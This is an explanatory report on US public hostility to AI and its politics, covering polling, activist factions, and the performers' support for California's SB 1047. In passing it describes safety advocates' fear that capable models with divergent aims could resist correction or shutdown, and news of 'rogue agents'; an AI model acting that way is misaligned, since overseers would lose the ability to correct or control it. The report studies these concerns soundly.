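# How grassroots hostility toward AI shapes the politics of AI safety

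## The groups hostile to AI and what AI safety advocates want

Hostility to artificial intelligence in the United States has several sources. Actors and illustrators object to companies copying their work. Parents worry about what chatbots tell their children, and homeowners fight the construction of nearby data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. AI safety advocates are a different and much smaller group of people and organizations whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it or someone using it to kill on a mass scale. The safety advocates and the other groups began independently, but since about 2023 their politics have become hard to separate. In March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a national halt to data center construction, he named the economy, privacy and "our very survival" in one sentence,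 according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

Safety advocates need allies because their own protests are small. That same month, about 200 people joined a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race, then the largest AI safety protest in the United States. Earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. Six months before the march, hundreds of residents attended a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose one data center, and they were still there after two in the morning.

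### What AI safety advocates fear and ask for

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the worry about AI to the Extropians, an internet mailing list where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice around 1995. Its members were techno-optimists who wanted to speed up the development of thinking machines. Yudkowsky came to fear them instead, and by the early 2000s he was writing about the catastrophes such machines might cause.

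Companies train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well. AI safety advocates argue that nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the model will aim for in a new situation. They worry that if a model becomes better than people at planning and programming while its aims differ from its makers', its makers may be unable to correct it or switch it off. Advocates use the term existential risk for the worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. They also fear that someone could use a capable model to make a biological weapon.

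In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, among the signers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, though they run companies that build the kind of AI the statement warned about. Partly for this reason, some critics took the warning for advertising.

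AI safety advocates want governments to adopt measures ranging from disclosure rules to a pause in development. The mildest request is that developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, publish how they assess dangers and report serious incidents. A stronger request is for testing before release, in which specialists, preferably from outside the company, try to make a model do dangerous things (known as red-teaming). Under the stricter proposals, a regulator could hold back a model that fails. Liability rules would make a developer pay when its model helps to cause harm, giving it a financial reason not to rush. A pause would stop companies from training more powerful models, either for a fixed time or until they could show that doing so was safe.

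The pause proposed by the protest group PauseAI (2024) would involve a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, with the power to approve large training runs. Nobody could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, without a guarantee of safety. One test of "more powerful" is whether the training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold leading developers passed long ago. Soon after GPT-4's release, the proposal meant not building the next generation of models, but read literally today, it would halt nearly all frontier work.

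A looser demand has attracted far more signers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in." According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signers included Hinton and Steve Bannon, the nationalist broadcaster and former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signers and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The wording probably helped attract them, because the preamble lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties before extinction,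 so a person could sign without believing much of what Yudkowsky believes.

### The quarrel with AI ethics critics

AI ethics critics are researchers and campaigners who put present harms first: bias, surveillance, labor abuse and corporate power. Like safety advocates, they doubt that the industry will restrain itself, but they have often been among those advocates' sharpest opponents. The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount ethics researchers' complaint that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. The institute's reasons were broader than its critics allowed, since in *Policymaking In The Pause* it asked for time to consider AI's ethical and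 social implications as well as its safety.

Much of the dispute is about where the danger comes from. Safety advocates think it rises with capability, so they want to regulate frontier models, and a threshold based on the size of the training run is a sensible way to identify them. Ethics critics focus on who uses a system and whom they use it on. Software that screens job applicants or flags welfare claims can do harm at any size, and a rule that applies only to the largest models doesn't cover it.

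The two camps also tend to interpret the companies' forecasts differently. Rapid progress is the safety advocates' main reason to worry, while many critics regard forecasts of it as sales talk. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, calls the promise of superintelligence "speculative hype" that rests on beliefs too odd for the mainstream to examine.

Some people on the safety side think the division is exaggerated. The essay *We are fighting a shared battle*, published on a forum that many safety advocates read, argues that both kinds of harm come from human decisions to build and deploy AI, and that both would end if companies and users stopped. The argument holds for a complete stop but is less helpful for partial measures, because a legislator drafting a bill still has to decide whether it covers biological weapons or hiring software, and may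 have the votes for only one.

### The inside game

Until about 2023 the safety field made its case mostly in private. Its members took jobs in AI companies, government offices and think tanks and tried to persuade the people around them, an approach known as the inside game. This was partly a matter of temperament. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (late 2025) quotes Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, as saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting." The field also had little to say about the things most people worry about. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Jasmine Sun, who writes about the politics of AI, recalls mentioning an interest in AI's effects on work to safety researchers in early 2025 and being told, "I don't worry much about short-term harms."

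The approach produced results once governments took an interest. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a transparency regime for AI developers. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading laboratories to test those laboratories' models, and other countries copied it. Safety advocates working within European regulatory bodies helped get red-teaming and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act, which passed in 2024. Transformer also reports that safety researchers inside the companies won a significant share of computing power for their own work, although some outsiders suspected that this mainly improved the companies' reputations while they carried on as before.

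Several of these gains did not last. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which told federal officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. The order was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal power to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describe it as a gift to industry lobbyists at the expense of groups that had spent years pressing for state rules.

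The efforts that survived best provide expertise but cannot compel companies to do anything. Britain's institute still tests models, and the series of scientific reviews that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit continues. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It covers both sides of the ethics quarrel. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, its categories include loss of control and malicious use as well as effects on the labor market. None of the inside game's gains had many voters behind it, which made them easy to undo.

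### The hostile publics

The people who might supply those voters want a variety of things, and some of them want nothing from Washington at all.

Artists and performers want companies to get their consent and pay them when training models on their work or imitating their faces or voices. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 partly over AI. The actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and the writers won a rule that studios may not replace them with AI. They want the government to write similar protections into law. Journalists have the same interest in copyright, because AI companies also train on news articles. They also decide how the public hears about extinction warnings, and some are wary of those warnings. Brian Merchant, whose newsletter *Blood in the Machine* collects accounts of jobs lost to AI, told Understanding AI that Sanders's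 remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

Unions agree that AI threatens jobs but have not settled on a remedy. Merchant doubted that even the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, could say what AI policy the federation wants. So far, unions have worked mostly through contracts and local campaigns, such as the one against driverless cars in Boston. The building trades unions want the construction jobs that data centers bring.

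Parents and child-safety groups want companies to answer for chatbots that expose teenagers to sexual material or encourage suicide. Many ask for a legal duty of care and for age checks. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation agree that companies should be accountable but object to age checks because the checks would require adults to identify themselves online.

Neighbors of data centers complain about water, electricity bills and the loss of farmland. They usually want the local planning board to reject the project, or a data center moratorium, which is a temporary ban on new construction. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one, suspending environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). These campaigns cross party lines unusually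 easily for American politics. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that nearly 200 activists who gathered in Virginia included both Republicans and Democrats.

Politicians have begun to combine these complaints into AI populism, which presents AI as something that billionaires and technology companies impose on ordinary people. On the left, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to ban data center construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. The contents of that law are undecided, which is part of the proposal's appeal. Sun observes that AI also gives Sanders a new reason for policies he already wanted, such as a tax on billionaires.

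On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri puts lost jobs and child safety first and has joined a Democrat on a bill to track layoffs caused by AI. Humans First, a group led by Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, campaigns against data centers in the name of an "America First AI policy." It is uncertain how much of the right the group represents. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source who denied that anyone in the group had influence in the White House, and some conservatives accuse it of astroturfing, or making a funded campaign look like spontaneous public support. Conservatives remain divided over AI, as Nicastro observes in *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (2026), but many right-wing populists agree that states should keep the power to write their own AI laws.

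### Six factions

In 2023 it was still possible to describe the argument over AI without mentioning populists. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) sorted the participants into people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by present ones, and people with business or national security in mind. By November 2026 Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, needed six groups. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts them by belief and money:

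- The Tech Right, with venture capital and OpenAI money behind it, expects abundance from AI, thinks regulation helps China, and wants one federal law to override the states.
- AI Safety holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that frontier developers need binding rules now. Much of its political money comes from Anthropic, itself a frontier developer.
- AI Ethics has influence but spends nothing on elections.
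- AI Populists, with support from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, say the problem is who controls AI.
- MAGA Populists are mainly voters who have turned against data centers, together with Republican candidates whom campaign groups from both the safety side and the industry side courted.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

In the guide *The AI Factions*, as it stood in September, Gage writes that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, discrimination to another and the protection of children to a third, while the Tech Right takes it to mean an attempt by big companies to write their own rules. A politician can therefore promise "AI safety" to all of them and mean very little by it. Gage also finds the safety faction split between those around Yudkowsky who want to shut down frontier development and those around Anthropic and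 the funder Coefficient Giving who would rather steer it.

Gage is not a neutral observer, because her institute exists to serve some of the people she describes. The Higher Ground Institute says its job is to help "progressive organizations" use new technology, and Higher Ground Labs said when announcing the launch that the institute would help propel Democratic groups forward. Gage calls the AI Populists the accountability wing of the progressive movement and describes them kindly, as open to the technology and opposed to the oligarchy around it. Sun describes AI populists as less reasonable people who hardly care whether a chatbot is useful or a driverless car prevents accidents. Both descriptions probably fit some people. These factions are made up of organizers, donors and politicians, though, and a resident of Howell Township who stayed until two in the morning need not belong to any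 of them.

Groups that share an anger at AI companies do not necessarily want the same policies. A remedy reduces catastrophic risk only if it changes how companies build or release their most capable models, and most of the hostile groups did not design their remedies to do that. Some remedies would still have that effect. For example, PauseAI supports a ban on training with copyrighted material partly because it would slow progress toward superintelligence. Moratoria on data centers may not reduce the risk at all. Sun's friends in the industry say that moratoria merely push data centers abroad, and Sun thinks this is probably right. The answers below are first estimates, based only on how each remedy would work.

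| Grievance | Remedy sought | Would it also reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train on creative work and journalism without permission | Consent, payment, limits on training data | A ban might slow development; a duty to pay probably would not |
| AI replaces or monitors workers | Contract limits, tracking of layoffs | Hardly; these govern the use of AI, not its development |
| Chatbots harm children | Duty of care, liability, age checks | Liability might make developers more careful; age checks would not |
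| Data centers raise bills and change the landscape | Local refusals, moratoria | Possibly, if a ban is wide enough that builders cannot go elsewhere |
| Billionaires control AI (populist left) | National moratorium until Congress passes an AI law | Depends on what the law contains |
| Washington overrides the states (populist right) | No federal preemption | Only where states pass rules for frontier models |
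| AI systems discriminate and spy (AI ethics critics) | Bias audits, limits on surveillance | Mostly not, though disclosure rules can serve both aims |

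## How widespread hostility to AI is and what it is about

Polls using different methods show that more Americans dislike AI than like it, and that the gap widened between 2025 and 2026. Disliking AI is different from being angry about it or voting on it, though campaigners often treat such polls as evidence of anger or votes. The direction of opinion on AI is clearly negative, and its intensity, or how strongly people feel, is moderate. Its salience, or how much AI matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote, is very low.

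### Widely disliked, rarely a priority

Between February 27 and March 3, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings toward a series of people, groups and things, from very positive to very negative. 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. AI's net rating of minus 20 was slightly worse than the minus 18 for ICE, the federal immigration police. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* used this comparison to argue that public frustration is wider than safety advocates realize.

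It probably is, but the net score overstates the anger. In the same poll, 47% of voters felt very negative about ICE, while only 22% felt that way about AI. Another 27% were neutral on AI, compared with 6% on ICE. AI scored badly mainly because so few voters like it. Many people also chose milder words when YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens pick any terms that described their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" came first with 54%, ahead of "concerned" with 47% and "skeptical" with 38%.

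The most quoted figure of the year comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between March 19 and 23. It found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34% thought it would do more good than harm. In April 2025 the figures were 44% and 38%, and the change is too large to be sampling error.

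Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey conducted with Bentley University, offered a third answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it. Another 39% said AI does more harm, and 9% said more good. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, so the comparison is inexact, but many of Quinnipiac's 55% would probably choose a middle answer if they had one. The share in Gallup's polling who see more harm rose from 31% in 2025, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%.

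In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. The government and poor leadership were named by 28%, and economic problems of any kind by another 28%. Fewer than 1% mentioned the advancement of computers or technology, the category that would include AI. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the monthly figure stayed at 1% or below from April into the autumn. The question can undercount concern about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to it might answer "unemployment," but only 1% gave that answer in July.

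Voters can quickly come to care about an issue they had given little weight. In a discussion published in the magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis for this to happen with AI. Another participant pointed to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the ruling was overturned.

### The complaints

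People evidently distinguish between uses of AI. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Fox News poll that asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. Privacy came out worst, with 63% saying AI hurts it and 13% saying it helps. The split was 56% to 21% on job creation and 42% to 27% on the national economy. Quinnipiac found that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, but that opinion was almost evenly split on health care.

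Americans worry more about AI's effect on jobs across the country than about losing their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Among people with jobs, only 30% were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete, up from 21%. This may be one reason why the worry is not yet a priority for many Americans, even though most share it.

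Distrust of the people leading AI development is at least as common as any particular complaint. In Quinnipiac's poll, 5% of respondents thought these people represented their interests, 47% thought they did not, and most of the rest said they didn't know enough to judge. Among respondents who claimed to know a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented. Some of this distrust is older than the technology. AI populism starts from the belief that the very rich and powerful are above the law and look out for each other, and 84% agreed with that statement when NBC News put it to part of its sample.

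*From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, describes how several people moved from a private grievance to politics. A pastor in Austin heard that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. A bassist in Boise found that AI had made songs out of copyrighted music, and two farmers in Indiana learned that a data center was coming 300 yards from their house. None of them had been politically active before. The bassist and his wife started a local branch of PauseAI, so a grievance about copyright led at least two people directly into an AI safety organization. By spring the branch had ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition.

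### How extinction can worry most people and still come last

People seldom mention extinction when they explain unprompted why they dislike AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, leaves it out of a long list of grievances that includes cheating in schools and deepfake pornography (Marcus, in *The growing AI backlash*). But many people say it worries them when pollsters ask. In a YouGov (2023) survey of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Quinnipiac's September report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as its first, found that 73% were concerned that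 future AI systems could threaten human survival.

A question of this kind suggests the idea to respondents, and agreeing requires nothing of them. Someone who considers the chance tiny but the outcome terrible could also say they are "concerned about the possibility." Another YouGov survey in 2023, which asked about nine ways humanity might end, shows how readily people agree. In it, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause the end of humanity, and a quarter thought the same of an alien invasion. One in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine.

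Asking people to compare their concerns removes most of this effect, because even someone who worries about everything worries about some things more than others. The research group Seismic compared the public's concerns about AI in 2025, and Transformer reports that existential risk came last in every demographic group. Similarly, when YouGov asked about many dangers in the same form, 84% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

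| Poll | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Say how concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | Say how likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Say how concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
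| Seismic, 2025, in Transformer | Compare existential risk with other concerns about AI | Last in every demographic group |
| Gallup, July 2026 | Name the country's most important problem, without a list | Fewer than 1% name technology |

These results are compatible with one another. Alex McCoy, who works on the left for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that people are preoccupied with what they feel now, and that "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Most voters share safety advocates' fear, but the advocates can't show that many voters would punish a legislator for ignoring it.

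AI safety policies are also popular, at least when poll questions don't mention China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to weigh the risk of lightly regulated companies against the risk of strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% thought the companies were the bigger risk, while a third chose the strict rules and 23% were unsure.

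### Party, income, sex and age

Quinnipiac's March poll allows the fullest comparison between groups.

| Group | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Very concerned about AI | Government not doing enough to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | 59% |
| Independents | 58% | 42% | 80% |
| Democrats | 59% | 49% | 88% |
| Men | 49% | 32% | 72% |
| Women | 61% | 44% | 75% |
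| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 55% | 35% | 78% |
| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 58% | 39% | 74% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 60% | 40% | 74% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 41% | 31% | 75% |

Majorities in both parties expect harm, and the gap between them is only seven points. Democrats feel more strongly, though, and are much more dissatisfied with regulation, probably partly because the government in question was Donald Trump's. When Napolitan asked about regulation without mentioning the current government, Republicans were slightly more worried than Democrats about leaving companies alone, by 48% to 42%. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. When NBC News asked which would deal with AI better, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls the lack of polarization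 "particularly striking" when the parties disagree on almost everything else.

Dislike of AI is still bipartisan, but fear that it will cause human extinction is becoming a liberal concern. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this fear. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Since this is the fear that matters most to safety advocates, they could lose Republican votes they currently have a chance of winning if it becomes associated with liberals.

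Income divides Americans on AI more than party does. Those in households earning over $200,000 were the only group in the table with a majority (52%) expecting more good than harm. The group is small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) had found a stark income divide a year earlier. This divide suits politicians who describe AI as a project of the rich.

Women are more negative about AI than men in every poll that reports the difference. Transformer cites Seismic's finding that women are over twice as concerned as men, a far wider gap than Quinnipiac found. Women also use AI less for many purposes. YouGov found that 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help write code.

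Opinion of AI has worsened fastest among young adults. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, from well below the national figure to above it. In another Gallup survey, cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 were hopeful about AI. Jobs are a likely cause, since 81% of Gen Z in Quinnipiac's poll expected fewer jobs. But Quinnipiac found young people no more negative than older people about AI's harm in daily life.

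The global mood is different from the American one. Axios cites Stanford University data in which the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Britain seems closer to the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* records growing unease there in September 2026. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people in Britain with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits in a range of AI applications.

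### Use and dislike grow together

Americans are using AI more as their opinion of it worsens. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac's figure for harm rose by 11 points, while the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% and the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters had recently used a service such as ChatGPT, and 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. At least 13% of voters, and probably many more, were therefore in both groups.

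People's use of AI does not mean their dislike of it is shallow. In YouGov's 2023 survey of threats to humanity, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. People can also resent the AI industry while finding its products useful. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. A farmer who finds ChatGPT helpful may still not want a data center next door, and giving up the chatbot would not stop the construction.

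People's behavior suggests a limit to what they will give up to oppose AI. Marcus counts QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's ChatGPT, among the signs of the backlash, but surveys up to March 2026 show no general decline in chatbot use. These surveys can't show whether the boycott hurt OpenAI, because they count ChatGPT together with its rivals, so a customer who switches still appears as a user. Switching would do little for safety advocates unless the companies began to compete on caution, because it moves revenue from one developer of frontier models to another without changing the pace of development.

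### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. The news spread worldwide, and pollsters soon began conducting surveys.

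Alarming headlines followed on September 16. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Both figures are higher than the 53% in the Yahoo News survey eleven months before, but the questions differed, and answers about extinction depend heavily on wording. A majority already thought AI likely to destroy humanity before Coxon resigned. The rise among liberals that YouGov measured took place over three years, so it is no better a test of whether the resignation changed opinion.

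The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which in September repeated its March question about whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life. The share expecting more harm was 53%, against 55% in March, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. Gallup's measure of AI's salience did not jump either. The warnings may have made people more afraid of extinction, but they don't seem to have made people expect more harm from AI in daily life or rank it higher among national problems.

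Quinnipiac's September poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Even after weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. Safety advocates worry about both, but they may find it easier to win public support for rules against misuse than for rules to prevent loss of control.

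## How artists and performers came to support AI safety bills

Visual artists were among the first to organize against generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. In December 2022 they staged a mass protest on ArtStation, a website where illustrators show their portfolios, and within a year artists and writers had filed at least six class-action lawsuits in American courts. They objected that companies had copied their work without permission to train models that would compete with them, not that AI might cause human extinction. But in September 2024 the main American actors' union and more than 125 Hollywood figures asked California's governor to sign a bill about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI models acting with little human supervision.

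### Lawsuits as a way to slow AI

Some AI safety advocates had considered an alliance with artists well before that. In late 2022 and 2023, they debated on their online forums whether to back the artists' campaign, and especially whether to help pay for lawsuits. Supporters thought the companies were already breaking copyright and privacy law, so the lawsuits wouldn't depend on new legislation. They also hoped that funding artists would ease the conflict with AI ethics critics, who had been helping artists but had little money. One supporter compared safety advocates to an environmental group that opposes a coal plant because of its carbon emissions. The supporter argued that the group should help neighbors who sue because the plant would spoil their view, since losing in court could keep the plant from opening.

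The comparison fails if the neighbors would accept a payment and let the plant open. One advocate who welcomed the lawsuits warned in 2023 that royalties might likewise satisfy many artists without making AI safer. Opponents of the alliance pointed out that AI progress depends on computing power and better algorithms as well as data, so limiting data alone might change what kind of AI companies build without slowing them much. It could also deprive safety researchers of material they need, and a badly aimed law could be hard to replace later. Others worried that lawsuits would take too long or antagonize sympathetic people inside the companies. Supporters replied that angry artists would influence the law anyway, so safety advocates might as well join them early and suggest better rules.

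Court rulings since then mostly favor the skeptics. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a copyright bill, describes the main cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The judge did not extend that exception to Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated copies, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each author. By then it had begun buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them, which the judge allowed. A developer with enough money can therefore keep training on the same kind of material.

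In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a second judge also ruled for the developer but predicted that authors with better evidence of lost sales would often win. A third judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that used a rival's case summaries to build a legal search tool. An appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026 but distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). A future ruling could still make training much harder. So far the lawsuits have made data more expensive, which modestly slows companies that spend billions on computing.

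### From strike terms to state law

Performers first negotiated protections against AI with their employers. The actors' strike of 2023 lasted 118 days, and AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending it, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The contract that ended the strike requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the performer's face or voice, and to pay for using it. Like the writers' contract of the same year, it binds studios but not the companies that train AI models, and it doesn't help performers who work outside it.

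SAG-AFTRA therefore sponsored two bills in California, where a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. AB 2602 prohibits contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work, unless the contract describes the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 prohibits digital replicas of dead performers without the consent of their estates. Neither bill met much resistance. According to SAG-AFTRA, a Senate committee approved AB 1836 by 11 votes to 0. The full Senate passed AB 2602 by 37 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2024 at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles, with its president, Fran Drescher, beside him.

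SB 1047 was already awaiting his decision that day.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety as one of its sponsors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. Its computing threshold was ten times the one in PauseAI's treaty proposal, and it would have regulated the models it covered, whereas PauseAI wanted to stop them.

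The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage. They also included deaths or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

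Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a version of the plan with trade secrets removed. It also had to test the model before release and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, and they could not punish employees who reported dangers.

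The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. A court could add damages to the penalty. The safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that the required safeguards mostly came down to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

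None of this dealt with copyright or performers' likenesses. Someone whose voice a company had cloned would have had no claim under SB 1047.

### Why performers backed it anyway

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom then had a month to sign or veto it. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a group that helps elect progressive women, each wrote to him asking him to sign. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published the letters. The Service Employees International Union, which has nearly two million members, also supported the bill. SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other AI bills that year, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. It had never before endorsed an AI bill that did not directly concern entertainment.

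In its letter, SAG-AFTRA described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, then its own members' experiences, including fake pornography and stolen likenesses. The union said it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses." NOW relied on experts' warnings and argued that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women." It also reminded Newsom why women had voted for him. Fund Her warned about a race to build "the first independent thinking AI." Both women's groups compared AI to social media, which they thought governments had regulated too late.

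On September 24 the Hollywood figures published their own open letter. The signers included Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign* (2024). They thanked Newsom for the laws on digital replicas and said this bill was "about protecting everyone." They also reminded him of their political support, writing "We voted for you." One signer, the director J.J. Abrams, had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign.

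Performers stood to gain from AI safety bills only indirectly, if at all. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. The same reasoning suits a performers' union, because once a state has imposed duties on AI developers over the industry's objections, the next bill, perhaps one about training data, may be easier to pass. Some performers also believed that what had happened to them would soon happen to others, and Jason Winston George, an actor on SAG-AFTRA's board, called the union's members "the canaries in the coal mine."

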